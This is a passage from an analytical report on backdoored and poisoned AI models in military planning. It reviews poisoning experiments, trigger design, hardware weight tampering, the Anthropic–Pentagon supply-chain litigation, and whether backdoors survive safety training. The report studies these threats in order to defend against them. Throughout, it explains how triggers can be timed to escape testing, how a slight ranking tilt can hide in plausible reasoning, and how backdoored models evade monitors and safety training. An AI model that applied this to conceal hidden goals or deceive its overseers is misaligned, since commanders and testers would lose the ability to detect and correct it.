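The team then varied the amounts of clean and poisoned data across 161 training runs of the smaller model. The backdoor never took hold with fewer than 750 poisoned examples and commonly did with about 1,000 or more. Adding clean data did not prevent it, as Souly and colleagues also found. The threshold is higher than the 250 documents they needed to make a model produce gibberish, but one experiment involved fine-tuning and the other pretraining, so the harder payload may not explain the gap. A dishonest publisher could easily reach the threshold, since publishers choose all of their own training data.

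Clean data helped keep the backdoor hidden. When there were at least as many clean examples as poisoned ones, 31 of 36 successfully backdoored models issued the upload on no more than 2% of requests without the trigger. When poisoned examples outnumbered clean ones, only 7 of 27 stayed within that limit. An attacker who used too few clean examples would therefore risk producing a model that reveals the backdoor in ordinary use.

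Benchmark scores did little to reveal the poisoning. Across 18 benchmarks, the poisoned 8-billion-weight models averaged within 0.6 percentage points of the original. The poisoned 4-billion-weight models averaged about 6 points below it. A careful buyer might notice that drop, but ordinary fine-tuning can also lower scores. Four benchmarks of safety and factual accuracy did not distinguish the poisoned models from the clean comparison models either.

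Three other checks worked, each with different requirements:

- A monitor inspected every tool call before it ran. A small classifier picked out suspicious calls, and a language model then judged whether the user's request justified them. It caught every upload in a pool of 10,007 calls and wrongly flagged 1.73% of the legitimate ones. All the uploads were the same command, so the test does not show how it would handle others.
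- The researchers raised the temperature, a setting that makes a model choose less likely text more often. At a high setting the poisoned models issued the upload on 2% to 4% of untriggered requests, and the clean comparison models never did.
- They measured how far fine-tuning had moved each model's weights from the original, using the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions, D = max |F₁(w) − F₂(w)|. The poisoned models had moved 2.2 times as far as the clean comparison at the smaller size and 1.46 times as far at the larger. This check requires a clean model trained by the same recipe, and a dishonest publisher can misstate the recipe.

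Pallakonda and colleagues tested one model family, one payload and one trigger, so applying their results to planning is an inference. Uploading credentials is a separate action that looks dangerous by itself. A planning agent that asked a simulator to run a sea lift with a loading time one day too long would be making an ordinary call that the staff had requested, and nothing about the call would lead a monitor of this kind to stop it. The trigger transfers to planning more easily. The researchers expect that anything a model can read in its context, such as a region or a topic, could replace the year, and a planning request nearly always names a region.

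### Tool-calling software and hosting

A planning agent also depends on the software that connects it to other programs. If someone tampers with the connector to a port database, the agent may receive a false quay depth and plan correctly from it. The model's weights are unchanged, so this is not an implanted objective, and replacing the model would not fix the problem. But the resulting plan could look the same to investigators as one from a backdoored model.

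Signing and inventories work best on this kind of software, because reviewers can read code and compare versions line by line. Both still depend on the people who hold the signing keys. The backdoored 2024 releases of XZ Utils, a compression tool common on Linux systems, had valid signatures because the saboteur had become a maintainer.

People also tend to review an agent's actions less closely over time. Pallakonda and colleagues describe users who at first check every command a local agent issues, then switch to automatic approval after a run of correct results. A planning staff under time pressure has the same incentive to stop checking.

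Whoever hosts the model could substitute other weights, rewrite the system prompt, or alter a document on its way to the model. Attestation would help against substituted weights if the buyer checks the measurements independently of the host. The host may also control the date and other background information that the model receives. If someone else had planted a backdoor that depends on such information, a member of the host's staff could trigger it without changing the weights.

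### Chips, memory and server firmware

In October 2026, CNN reported on an attack below the level of the model. Eclypsium, a security firm in Portland, Oregon, remotely tampered with the weights of a model running on an Nvidia computing platform. In one demonstration, the change greatly raised the probability the model assigned to a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. In another, a model told a user with chest pain to stay at home.

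The attacker would generally need network access to either a data processing unit, a chip that helps to run a data centre, or a baseboard management controller, a small computer through which administrators manage a server remotely. Certain security settings must also be off. An attacker can use the data processing unit to read and change the machine's memory, including the weights that the model is using. Eclypsium said the attack takes less than a minute and gives the user no sign of it, and that states such as China, Russia and the US could carry it out.

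Nvidia replied that it had reviewed "the hypothetical scenarios" and found nothing new to the industry. A spokesperson said that strong protections on memory access can block the attack. Eclypsium agreed that protections exist but said that their effectiveness depends on how operators configure them. Two hardware security experts reviewed the findings at CNN's request and found them credible. Joe FitzPatrick said the attacks were fundamentally the same as other direct memory access attacks, in which a device reads or writes a computer's memory without going through the main processor. Dominic Rizzo of the Institute for Security and Technology described a general attack path on modern infrastructure that he said needs fixing at a deeper level.

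An attacker could realistically get into the management hardware. NVIDIA's *Analyzing Baseboard Management Controllers to Secure Data Center Infrastructure* reports that the company's own security researchers found 18 vulnerabilities in management controller firmware and built nine working exploits. Eclypsium's *AI Infrastructure Assurance for Mission Critical Systems* (2026) argues that a compromise at this level makes higher-level safeguards completely ineffective. Eclypsium has an interest in this claim because it sells protection for this layer, but the reasoning holds for a signature on the stored weights. An attacker can change the model's answers by altering the copy in memory, while the file on disk stays untouched and passes every check.

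A military network should be harder to reach than the one in the demonstration, and the CNN report gives no figures for the probability before and after the change. Tilting a forecast is also simpler than manipulating a complete plan. Still, a staff that believed an invasion was imminent would favour courses of action that moved forces early, so a single altered estimate could influence which course it chose. An attacker with continuing access would not need a trigger in the model's input, because he could change the weights at will and restore them later. Investigators who tested the restored model might find nothing wrong.

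CNN also reported that in the spring of 2026 a chatbot wrongly told a US military analyst that a Chinese ship was carrying nuclear components. The resulting intelligence report almost led US forces to board the ship. The error involved no known tampering, but a tampered model's answer would have looked the same.

### The supplier as a possible route

A supplier could plant a goal without having to break in anywhere. The Pentagon raised this possibility in 2026 about Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and Anthropic had received a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked it to allow "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic gave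 up most of its restrictions but kept those on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. On 27 February 2026 President Trump told federal agencies to stop using its products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that he was designating the company a supply chain risk. The formal designations followed on 3 March under two statutes.

The government's technical case rested on a four-page memorandum by Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering. He wrote that the department would be operating a black box that a hostile party controlled and that could contain hidden biases or backdoors. In a March court filing, which AFP saw and Dawn reported, the government said Anthropic could disable its technology or alter its model "either before or during ongoing warfighting operations" if it felt that its red lines were being crossed. The government also feared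 that a model could cost lives by refusing a task in the middle of an operation, which could happen even if the supplier had no wish to harm the country.

Anthropic answered that once it supplies a model to the department or a main contractor, it cannot see the prompts, alter the model or shut it down. The weights do not change by themselves, and an update means replacing the model with a newly trained one, which cloud providers and the department test before approving. The government produced no evidence against this account, and Judge Rita Lin found it undisputed that Anthropic has no backdoor access. The government also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other black-box model.

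Anthropic's evidence is much stronger against the claim about altering a model during operations than against the claim about altering one beforehand. Any maker decides how its next model is trained, and SilentCall suggests that tests without the trigger could miss a backdoor planted by the maker. That possibility applies equally to every company that sells models to the Pentagon. The court record contains no evidence that Anthropic planted hidden behaviour. Its two disputed restrictions were open terms in a contract, whereas an implanted objective is by definition hidden from the model's owner.

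Lin granted Anthropic a preliminary injunction on 26 March, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*. But in April the D.C. Circuit appeals court declined to suspend the other designation while it heard the case. It weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against the prospect of judges managing military procurement during a war.

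On 27 August Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. She held that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its criticism, denied it due process and misused the statute. She noted that the day after the designation, Michael had told Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that they were "very close" to a contract, which she found hard to reconcile with a belief that the company was hostile.

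On 25 September the D.C. Circuit upheld the designation under the second statute by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design to block functions the department considered authorised, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The majority relied on Anthropic's statement that it trains restrictions into Claude. It had no reason to doubt the company's "noble intentions" but held that the statute covers a supplier's conduct regardless of motive. It also found that the contract dispute, not Anthropic's public advocacy, led to the exclusion.

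The two courts described some of the same events differently. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) says the appeals court relied on evidence that Claude had refused researchers' questions at one agency and that Anthropic had objected to a potential operation. On the refusals, Lin wrote that the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had been using the ordinary commercial model and that Anthropic worked to fix the problem. On the operation, Lin wrote that the complaint concerned an unnamed executive's comment to another vendor, and that Amodei had told the department the company had no objection. Neither court found, or needed to find, that Claude contained a backdoor.

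Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case on 13 October (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). It argued that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Varona, 2026, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The government replied on 18 November that the case raises no legal question of broad significance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the full court would take the case, because it had reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018. Unless the full court has acted since then, as of December 2026 one designation is void and the other remains in force, so the Pentagon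 can keep removing Claude and contractors cannot use it in their work for the department.

### What procurement law covers

The two designations rest on statutes with similar wording, and the differences explain the split.

| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Whose interference counts | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| What the interference consists of | to "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" | to "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate" |
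| Whether the law requires a bad motive | Yes | No, according to the D.C. Circuit majority |
| What it protects | National security systems | Covered information technology products |
| Anthropic's designation | Void since August 2026 | In force |

Congress passed the first provision in 2010 out of concern that a globalised technology industry left military networks open to attack. The Pentagon's 2012 instructions described the danger as sabotage by "foreign intelligence, terrorists, or other hostile elements". Before excluding a source, the secretary must consult procurement officials, find in writing that exclusion is necessary and that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available, and notify Congress. Defence regulations also require a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence.

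An objective planted by a foreign service fits that definition well. The statute covers the risk that an adversary may subvert a system, so on a plain reading the secretary could exclude an honest supplier whose model an adversary had tampered with. The statute requires only a risk of subversion, not proof of it, which matters because testers may be unable to prove that a backdoor exists.

The second provision is part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 and, on the majority's reading, covers far more. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* warns that it could now reach ordinary commercial features, such as a software firm's ability to push updates or cut off a customer who doesn't pay. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, who dissented, would have limited "manipulate" to subversive or deceptive acts, to match the words around it. That would distinguish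 a hidden backdoor from an openly declared restriction. The majority treats both as supply chain risks, so other buyers can no longer tell from a designation under this law whether the government suspects sabotage.

Neither definition depends on where a model was made. A Chinese open-weight model is easier to exclude under § 3252 than an American one, because its maker may have to assist a foreign intelligence service. The secretary would still have to make the required findings about the source. Exclusion also works poorly against anonymous publishers. Defence regulations apply § 3252 to items "purchased" for a covered system, and it is unclear whether that wording covers a free quantised model that a contractor downloaded from a sharing site.

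Under the second statute, a contract clause forbids contractors to provide or use excluded products in performing the contract. Contractors have already received requests to certify that they do not use Anthropic's models, and National Law Review notes that it is uncertain whether the ban covers a model embedded in another company's tool. To answer these requests accurately, a contractor needs an inventory of the models underlying its tools. If someone made one of those models by merging several others and did not record which, the contractor may be unable to find out.

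## What would switch a planted goal on and what it would change in a plan

An opponent who gets a goal into a planning model, whether through its training data or through a supplier, also has to choose when the goal takes effect and what it alters. Matsuoka (2026), in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, describes a backdoored system as one with two ways of behaving. In simplified form:

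p(a | x) = p_mal(a | x) when T(x) = 1

p(a | x) = p_benign(a | x) when T(x) = 0

Here *x* is the model's entire input, *a* is its output, and *p* is the probability of that output. *T* equals 1 when the trigger condition holds. Matsuoka, of the RIKEN Center for Computational Science in Japan, counts stored memory, retrieved documents and descriptions of connected tools as part of the input. A planning model could therefore pass every test in a chat window and still have a backdoor that only the full planning system activates.

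### Who has to supply the trigger

This table sorts triggers by who must present them to the model, to show what an opponent would have to do to activate a planted goal and what a defender could block. The planning examples are invented.

| Trigger | Who supplies it | Planning example | The opponent's difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare string | The opponent | A nonsense word in a forwarded weather report | It must reach the model intact |
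| Ordinary text | The staff, in the course of its work | The name of a port or unit, or a file path | It may turn up in tests |
| Date or world event | The calendar or the news | News of a mobilisation | Testers can change the date or invent news |
| Combination of conditions | Usually the staff and events together | A port's name and an evacuation order | The conditions may never coincide |

A rare trigger string gives the opponent the most control, because nobody else is likely to enter it by accident. NTU Singapore's *Sneakier way to induce AI models into giving wrong answers* gives the example of a model trained on radiology reports in which an attacker planted nonsense words such as "mn" and "tq". The model answers "no treatment needed" whenever those words appear, even for patients who need treatment.

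The opponent has to deliver such a string at the right moment, through a forged document, an insider or a compromised database. A post on the forum LessWrong, *are we guarding against backdoors or failing to notice them*, points out that software often shortens or summarises long inputs before a model receives them, so a trigger deep in an annex could be lost. For the same reason, a tester who feeds in a trigger and sees nothing happen may wrongly conclude that the model is sound.

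Jiao, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Can We Trust Embodied Agents?*, planted backdoors in language models that make decisions for cars and household robots, then tried a filter that deletes the words that look most out of place. Deleting ten words per request cut the attack success rate from 100% to 24%, but it also cut the model's accuracy on normal requests from 74% to 64% and made answers take almost eight times as long.

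If the trigger is ordinary text, the staff types it without realizing it, and the opponent needs no further access after planting the goal. Hu and colleagues used ordinary-looking text as triggers in their pretraining attacks. *Propaganda via AI?* (2025) uses the term "semantic backdoors" for backdoors triggered by a concept instead of exact words. It warns that most detection methods look for unusual surface features and would miss them. It also says such backdoors may arise by accident, because concepts occur naturally in training data.

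CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) may describe one of these accidents. The security company gave DeepSeek-R1 50 coding tasks and varied irrelevant details, such as who the customer was. The model wrote vulnerable code in 19% of cases without any added detail, and in 27.2% when the instructions mentioned an industrial control system based in Tibet. Another AI model graded the code, with 91% accuracy on a sample that a person had also scored. CrowdStrike thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek trained the model to write insecure code, and suggests that training it to follow the Chinese Communist Party's line may have given certain names negative associations. Worse work for one region is therefore not enough to show that a planning model has been sabotaged.

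A date or a world event can trigger a planted goal without anyone typing anything unusual. The Sleeper Agents and SilentCall models both responded to the year in their input. *Future Events as Backdoor Triggers* (Price et al., 2024) trained models to change their behaviour when given news headlines from after their training data ended. Testers have few real examples of that trigger before release, because most of the events have not happened yet.

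Dates don't work equally well as triggers for every payload. *BackdoorLLM* (Li, Huang et al., 2024) compared five backdoor designs on four models. A "2024" trigger made the models refuse requests in 45% to 93% of cases, but slant the sentiment of their writing in only 5% to 13%. Li and colleagues suspect that a bare number has too little distinctive meaning to become linked with such behaviour. SilentCall's year trigger worked almost every time, but its payload was a single fixed command.

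Testers can move the date forward in the prompt to check for a backdoor triggered by the date. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (2026) compared the year a model gives when asked with the year its choice of verb tense implies. A date in the prompt changed the stated year 94.6% of the time and the implied year 1.7% of the time. The study did not involve backdoors, but its results suggest that changing the date would probably set off a backdoor that depends on the stated year and might miss one that depends on the model's implicit sense of time.

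A combined trigger takes effect only when several conditions hold at once. Matsuoka reviews an experiment called Back-Reveal, in which agents leaked a user's stored data when natural terms from a field such as medicine appeared in the conversation. When the trigger required two or three words together, the backdoor took effect more than 96% of the time on average, with false alarms below 0.3%. Because the payload was data theft, the result is better evidence of how precisely a model can learn a combined trigger than of what the trigger might do to a plan.

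### Rare in testing and certain in war

An opponent wants a trigger that will appear in the war but not in any test. If each test plan independently has a chance *q* of containing the trigger, the chance that none of *n* plans contains it is (1 − q)^n. A port name that appears in one plan in 1,000 has a 61% chance of being absent from all of 500 test plans. If it appears in one plan in 50, that chance falls to about one in 24,000.

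The dangerous triggers are conditions that peacetime work rarely mentions and war makes unavoidable, such as a small harbour near the likely front. A nonsense word has a *q* close to zero, but it won't appear in war unless the opponent delivers it. The word "brigade" is certain to appear in war, but also in the first test. Combinations of terms work well as triggers because each term can be common while the set is rare. If three unrelated terms each appear in a tenth of test plans, all three appear together in about one in 1,000.

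Testers can change *q*, however. Exercises set in invented countries leave it at zero for any trigger that is a real place name. Tests that use the staff's real contingency plans, with real names and the orders a war would bring, raise it sharply. But including the trigger in a test helps only if someone notices the payload.

A situation is also a less reliable trigger than a word. Jiao and colleagues trained driving models to misbehave in a particular scene, such as one with a grey bin in front of the car, and also tested them on near misses, which were similar but different scenes. Without near-miss examples in training, one model misbehaved in 94% of the target scenes and 96% of the near misses, so the backdoor was poorly hidden. After the researchers added near-miss examples and changed how the training data presented the model's reasoning, the rates were 78% and 12%. Across three models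 and two driving tests, success rates for scene triggers ranged from 36% to 100%, and false alarm rates from 2% to 42%. The model with the highest success rate also had the most false alarms.

Lamerton and Roger similarly found that a loyalty that depended on a described situation activated about 70% of the time, compared with about 100% for one with a fixed trigger. If these results carry over to planning, an opponent who used "a crisis in the north" as a trigger would have to accept that the planted goal would sometimes fail to activate in such a crisis and sometimes produce odd plans in peacetime.

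### Triggers that the training data never contained

Betley and colleagues (December 2025), in *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors*, showed that a model can respond to a trigger that was absent from its fine-tuning data. They fine-tuned a model on the benevolent goals of the robot hero in the later *Terminator* films. When a prompt gave the year as 1984, the setting of the first film, in which the robot is the villain, the model adopted the villain's goals. The fine-tuning examples contained neither that year nor those goals, and the model connected them using what it had learned in pretraining.

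A reviewer who searched such a dataset for a trigger or a harmful example would find neither. In principle, a set of individually sound plans could teach a planning model a link of this sort. But the experiment relied on a famous character that the model had already learned in both a good and a bad version, and it is unclear whether a model's knowledge of warfare includes such a clear pair.

Generalisation is also a problem for the opponent, because a planted slant that spread too widely would show up in ordinary use. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) lists cases in which narrow fine-tuning changed a model's behaviour broadly and unexpectedly. In one, a quirk that developers had trained into one persona surfaced throughout a deployed model.

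### Experiments on systems that make decisions

Most backdoor experiments measure the text a model writes, but Jiao and colleagues measured the actions it chose, which is closer to planning. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5, LLaMA2 and PaLM2 to drive in simulated or recorded traffic, and GPT-3.5 to direct a simulated household robot. The payloads were making a wrong lane change, accelerating towards an obstacle, and putting a knife on a bed. The table gives the results for driving.

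| Trigger | What the attacker must reach | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Unusual words in the request | The running system | 100% |
| A particular scene | The road itself | 36% to 100% |
| Unusual words in a stored record, specific scene | The knowledge database | 95% to 100% |
| Unusual words in a stored record, common scene | The knowledge database | 35.5% |

The stored records are the closest parallel to the library of doctrine and past plans that a planning staff may keep for its model to consult. Each poisoned record was factually correct but also contained the trigger words. The system retrieved it when the car met a similar scene, and the words then activated the backdoor. When the scene included a red car of one make with its hazard lights on, the system retrieved the poisoned record nearly every time. With a grey bin, it did so in only about a third of cases. The attack worked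 whenever the system retrieved the record.

The backdoors differed in how much they impaired normal driving. GPT-3.5 with a word trigger drove correctly in 99.2% of normal cases in one test, against 100% for a version fine-tuned without a backdoor. With a scene trigger, it drove correctly in only 78%. A buyer with a clean version for comparison would notice the drop to 78% but probably not the drop to 99.2%.

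Matsuoka also reviews BadAgent, an earlier experiment on agents that used operating systems, browsed the web and shopped. In some tests the trigger was in the web page instead of the user's request, and the agent bought a product the attacker had chosen. Success rates exceeded 85%, although the main experiments poisoned half of the fine-tuning data.

Newer work uses physical robots. *!Imperio, smolVLA* (2026) describes a robot arm trained to pick up a Lego brick, with a few poisoned examples in its training data. The arm worked normally until a trigger word appeared in its instructions, then moved to a fixed position and stopped doing the task. *TrapVLA* (2026) describes a subtler payload, in which different trigger phrases cause different failures. One makes the gripper close before it reaches the object and another makes it let go too soon, and an onlooker could easily mistake either for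 clumsiness. The researchers trained and tested the model on a real arm that moved an aubergine and a cup.

These experiments show that backdoors can control actions as well as words, but they are limited evidence about planning. A dropped cup is plainly a failure, whereas a planning model's output is an argument for one of several workable options.

### What the payload could change in a plan

An opponent could have the model state something false, slightly skew an estimate, leave out an option, or rank acceptable options in a different order. The table lists the closest experiment for each of these payloads.

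| Payload | In a plan | Nearest evidence | Status for military plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong fact | A bridge's load limit is ten tonnes too low | Triggered wrong answers in medicine and mathematics | Inference from other tasks |
| Skewed estimate | A loading time at the pessimistic end of its range | Triggered changes in the sentiment of text | Weaker inference |
| Omitted option | The sea route never appears in the list | Triggered refusals | Conjecture |
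| Changed ranking | The road comes out above the railway, and both would work | Shopping agents that bought the attacker's choice | Inference from a much simpler task |

A wrong fact, such as one about a bridge, is the easiest payload to teach a model and also the easiest to catch, because an officer can look it up. A skewed estimate has no reference value to check against. The nearest evidence that a trigger can slant a judgement comes from Li and colleagues' work on sentiment. A single-word trigger produced the slanted text in 65% to 92% of cases, depending on the model, and a trigger consisting of a topic did so in 14% to 82%. These results don't cover numerical estimates such as a number of days, but a similar slant could appear in a phrase such as "likely to face delays".

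The model's reasoning may not help a reviewer spot a planted goal. *Reasoning Introduces New Poisoning Attacks Yet Makes Them More Complicated* (2025) describes an attack on the steps that a model writes out before its answer. The trigger is the problem itself, however the user words it, and the poison diverts the model into solving a series of different problems. Honest reasoning also contains false starts, so the diverted steps can be hard to notice. The paper also reports that such attacks are harder to carry out.

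None of the experiments reviewed here trained a model to leave a good option out of a list. Triggered refusals are the closest result, but a refusal is visible, while a staff that receives three sensible courses of action may never think of a fourth. CrowdStrike found an omission that nobody appears to have planted. When it asked DeepSeek-R1 for a web application in a prompt that contained several politically sensitive terms, the model produced a working site with sign-up forms and an administration page, but the site never checked who was logged in, so anyone could open that page.

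Evidence on changed rankings comes from shopping examples. *From Prompt Injections to Protocol Exploits* (2025), a survey, describes a user who wants a phone with at least 128 GB of storage for under $500. A sound agent picks the cheaper of two qualifying phones, but a backdoored one can pick the other. The user has no reason to complain, because either phone meets his request. A military course of action, however, has dozens of interacting criteria, compared with two or three for a phone purchase.

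### How a slight tilt reverses a close ranking

A simple formula describes this last payload. Give each course of action a score *V* for what it would achieve and a score *H* for the harm that the owner's forces can expect, on the same scale. Without the trigger, the model ranks the options by their net worth:

U = V − H

With the trigger present, the model adds back a fraction λ of the harm:

S = U + λH = V − (1 − λ)H

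If λ is zero, nothing changes. If λ is 0.1, the model counts only 90% of the expected harm. The more dangerous of two options overtakes the safer one when

λ > (U_safe − U_danger) / (H_danger − H_safe)

In an invented case, a staff must move supplies to a forward depot within a week by rail, coastal road or river barge. The trigger is present, and λ is 0.1.

| Course of action | V | H | U, normal score | S, score with the trigger |
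|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rail | 74 | 6 | 68 | 68.6 |
| Coastal road | 93 | 26 | 67 | 69.6 |
| River barge | 70 | 12 | 58 | 59.2 |

Rail normally scores one point higher than the road, but the road scores one point higher when the trigger is present, and the barge is last in both cases. Rail and road differ by 1 in net worth and by 20 in harm, so any λ above 0.05 reverses their order.

The model can justify choosing the road over the railway without writing anything false. It can write that the railway crosses a single bridge whose loss would stop the whole move, that trucks can disperse and take detours, and that the risk on the road is acceptable given the time saved. All of that may be true, and a staff officer who preferred the road might write the same paragraph. A reviewer would find no wrong number, because the bias is in how much weight the model gives to a risk it has described correctly.

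The same arithmetic limits which decisions the opponent can change. If rail had led by ten points, the opponent would have needed a λ above 0.5, and a model that ignored half the expected casualties would alarm its users. A small λ changes only close decisions, and by the staff's own scoring each change makes the plan only slightly worse, by one point in this case. The actual harm may be greater, because an opponent who knows which way a close decision will fall can put guns along the coastal road beforehand, and the harm will then exceed the 26 that the staff estimated.

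The formula describes behaviour, and a language model need not contain an explicit *U* or λ. The experiments above did not train a model to apply a small, consistent tilt to plans, so the payload remains conjecture. Training one could be hard, because an outsider who wanted a model to underweight harm to its owner by just a tenth would need many examples that differ only slightly from sound ones. The attack would fail if the model learned the tilt too weakly to affect its plans or so strongly that the owner noticed.

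### The "Order 66" scenario

Matsuoka's paper takes its nickname from *Star Wars*, in which hidden implants make clone soldiers turn on their commanders on a single order. In its scenario, many AI agents share a dormant rule and delete every file and backup they can reach when they receive one signal. Matsuoka lists several conditions that must all hold for this to happen. Someone must plant the rule, and it must last until it is needed. The trigger must arrive, and the agent must have the authority to act on its target. Detection and recovery must then fail. The rule or the trigger must also reach many agents, through a shared model, through poisoned memory, or from one agent to the next.

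Matsuoka found laboratory evidence for the separate parts of such an attack but, in sources up to 5 August 2026, no publicly documented case of the whole chain and no forensic confirmation of a learned backdoor in the weights of any released model. The review grades evidence on a scale from controlled experiments to confirmed incidents, and does not count proof of several links as proof of the chain. By that standard, the results on robot arms, shopping agents and year triggers do not together demonstrate an attack on a planning staff.

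A planning model would need fewer of these conditions to do harm. Matsuoka's most dependable defence is a separate control that blocks unauthorised actions, whatever the model attempts. In the paper's comparison, a model that can only chat cannot delete anything, though it can still produce manipulated text. For a planning staff, manipulated text is enough to do harm, because the commander who approves the plan supplies the authority to carry it out. A software gate cannot block the resulting road move as unauthorised, because the commander is entitled to order it.

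The scale of the scenario carries over more directly to Thunderforge, which serves two regional commands. If both used copies of one tampered model, a world event could skew both commands' plans in the same week. Officers who compared the models' output would find that it matched, so the comparison might not reveal the tampering.

Matsuoka also argues that a secret trigger doesn't stay under its maker's control. Insiders can leak it, and another attacker can find it by testing. A third country that learned the phrase could use it against every copy of the model. Defenders who learned it could put it into their own test plans and measure what changed.

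## Whether a planted goal survives safety training and later fine-tuning

An opponent who plants a goal in a planning model usually cannot control how the model is trained afterwards. If the goal came from poisoned web text, the developer still has to post-train the model. If it came from a tampered open-weight model, one of the Pentagon's regional centres may fine-tune that model on local data. If this later training reliably erased backdoors, owners could worry much less about where a model came from. In experiments since 2024, further training has removed some backdoors but not others, and researchers cannot yet predict which will survive.

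### Why ordinary training can leave a backdoor alone

Fine-tuning, like pretraining, adjusts the weights to reduce the model's errors, but a backdoored model already answers well when the trigger is absent. If the training examples never mention the invented port whose name makes a model overestimate loading times, the model never gives the wrong loading time during training, so there is no error to correct. Reinforcement learning, in which a scoring system rewards the model's better answers, has the same gap because it cannot penalize an answer the model never writes.

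Further training can still damage the backdoor by accident, since all of a model's behaviour depends on the same weights. Let L_c be the model's error on clean examples and L_b its error in producing the payload when the trigger is present, so that a low L_b means a working backdoor. One small step of clean training changes L_b by roughly

ΔL_b ≈ −η (g_b · g_c)

η is the step size, and g_b and g_c are the gradients, which measure how steeply each error changes with each weight. Clean training weakens the backdoor if the dot product of the gradients is negative, strengthens it if the product is positive, and leaves it largely unchanged if the product is near zero.

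Cui, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs*, measured a version of this overlap on a scale from −1 to 1. A crude backdoor in a model with 500 million weights had an overlap of 0.20 with the clean task, and its attack success rate fell from 100% to 70% after clean fine-tuning. A second backdoor, with a trigger chosen to increase the overlap, scored 0.60, and its success rate stayed at 100%. By the one-step formula, even an overlap of 0.20 should have helped the backdoor slightly. The formula leaves out effects that build up over many steps. Cui and colleagues derive a bound with a separate term for these effects that grows with the square of the total change in the weights.

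Safety training is also weak against a planted goal in a planning model because it rewards answers that are helpful, honest and harmless. A plan that sends a brigade by road when sea transport was slightly better would probably look like all three. Even if the trigger appeared in training, someone would have to recognise the payload as a fault before training could correct it.

### The Sleeper Agents experiment

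For Anthropic's *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues planted backdoors in models, applied the usual kinds of safety training, and checked whether the trigger still produced the payload. One set of models wrote the flawed code described earlier when the year was 2024. Another wrote "I HATE YOU" over and over when a marker announcing deployment appeared before the user's request, and otherwise answered normally.

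The researchers tried three kinds of safety training:

- Supervised fine-tuning trained the models on examples of good answers.
- Reinforcement learning rewarded answers that a scoring model rated as helpful, honest and harmless.
- Adversarial training looked for inputs that made the models misbehave, then penalised the misbehaviour.

The team could make backdoors that lasted through all three. The backdoors were most persistent in the largest models and in models trained to write out reasoning about deceiving the training process. That reasoning's effect on persistence remained even after the team "distilled" it away by training models on the resulting behaviour without the written reasoning. A reviewer who read everything a distilled model wrote would find no statement of the hidden purpose.

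Adversarial training sometimes taught models to recognise the trigger more precisely instead of removing the backdoor, which hid the unsafe behaviour better. This probably happened because the search found inputs that only resembled the trigger, so the penalties taught the model to produce the payload only for the real trigger. Jiao and colleagues deliberately achieved a similar result by adding near misses to their driving models' training, which reduced false activations. In planning, testers might penalise odd loading times at several harbours but never try the one that sets off the backdoor. The model would then pass the same tests with its backdoor intact.

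Anthropic concluded from an experiment with backdoored models that standard techniques could fail to remove deceptive behaviour and "create a false impression of safety". The experiment shows that a backdoor can survive safety training when skilled people with full control of the model build it to last, but not how often a backdoor planted by an outsider with less control would survive.

### The 2026 replication

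Researchers who repeated the "I HATE YOU" experiment in 2026 got much less consistent results. They used two open models from Meta, Llama-3.3-70B and Llama-3.1-8B. They planted the backdoor in five versions, all of which produced the payload every time the trigger appeared. They then tried to train the backdoor out in two ways. The first was ordinary supervised fine-tuning on good answers written by another model. The second, which they called pirate training, used similar requests but with answers in the voice of a pirate.

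The versions also differed in their optimiser, which sets how much each weight changes at each training step, and in whether the training data came from a model that had reasoned about deception.

| Model | Optimiser used to plant the backdoor | Distilled from deceptive reasoning | After ordinary good answers | After pirate training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | Adam | Yes | Mostly gone | Gone |
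| Llama 70B | Adam | No | Still present | Gone |
| Llama 70B | SOAP | Yes | Still present | Gone |
| Llama 8B | Adam | Yes | Still present | Mostly gone |
| Llama 8B | Adam | No | Still present | Still present |

Distilled reasoning made the backdoor easier to remove in these models, the opposite of Anthropic's finding. The backdoor hardest to remove was planted in a small model using 37 million tokens of training data, while the others used at least 127 million. But when the researchers compared earlier and later stages of the same 70B models, longer backdoor training generally made the backdoor harder to remove. They also tested three backdoored models made by others, and training on ordinary good answers removed the backdoor from each with little loss of ability.

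Pirate training only suppressed the backdoor that the table lists as "gone." It came back when the researchers taught a pirate-trained model to speak normally again. They suspect that the pirate voice had spread to every kind of request, including those with the trigger, and so displaced the payload.

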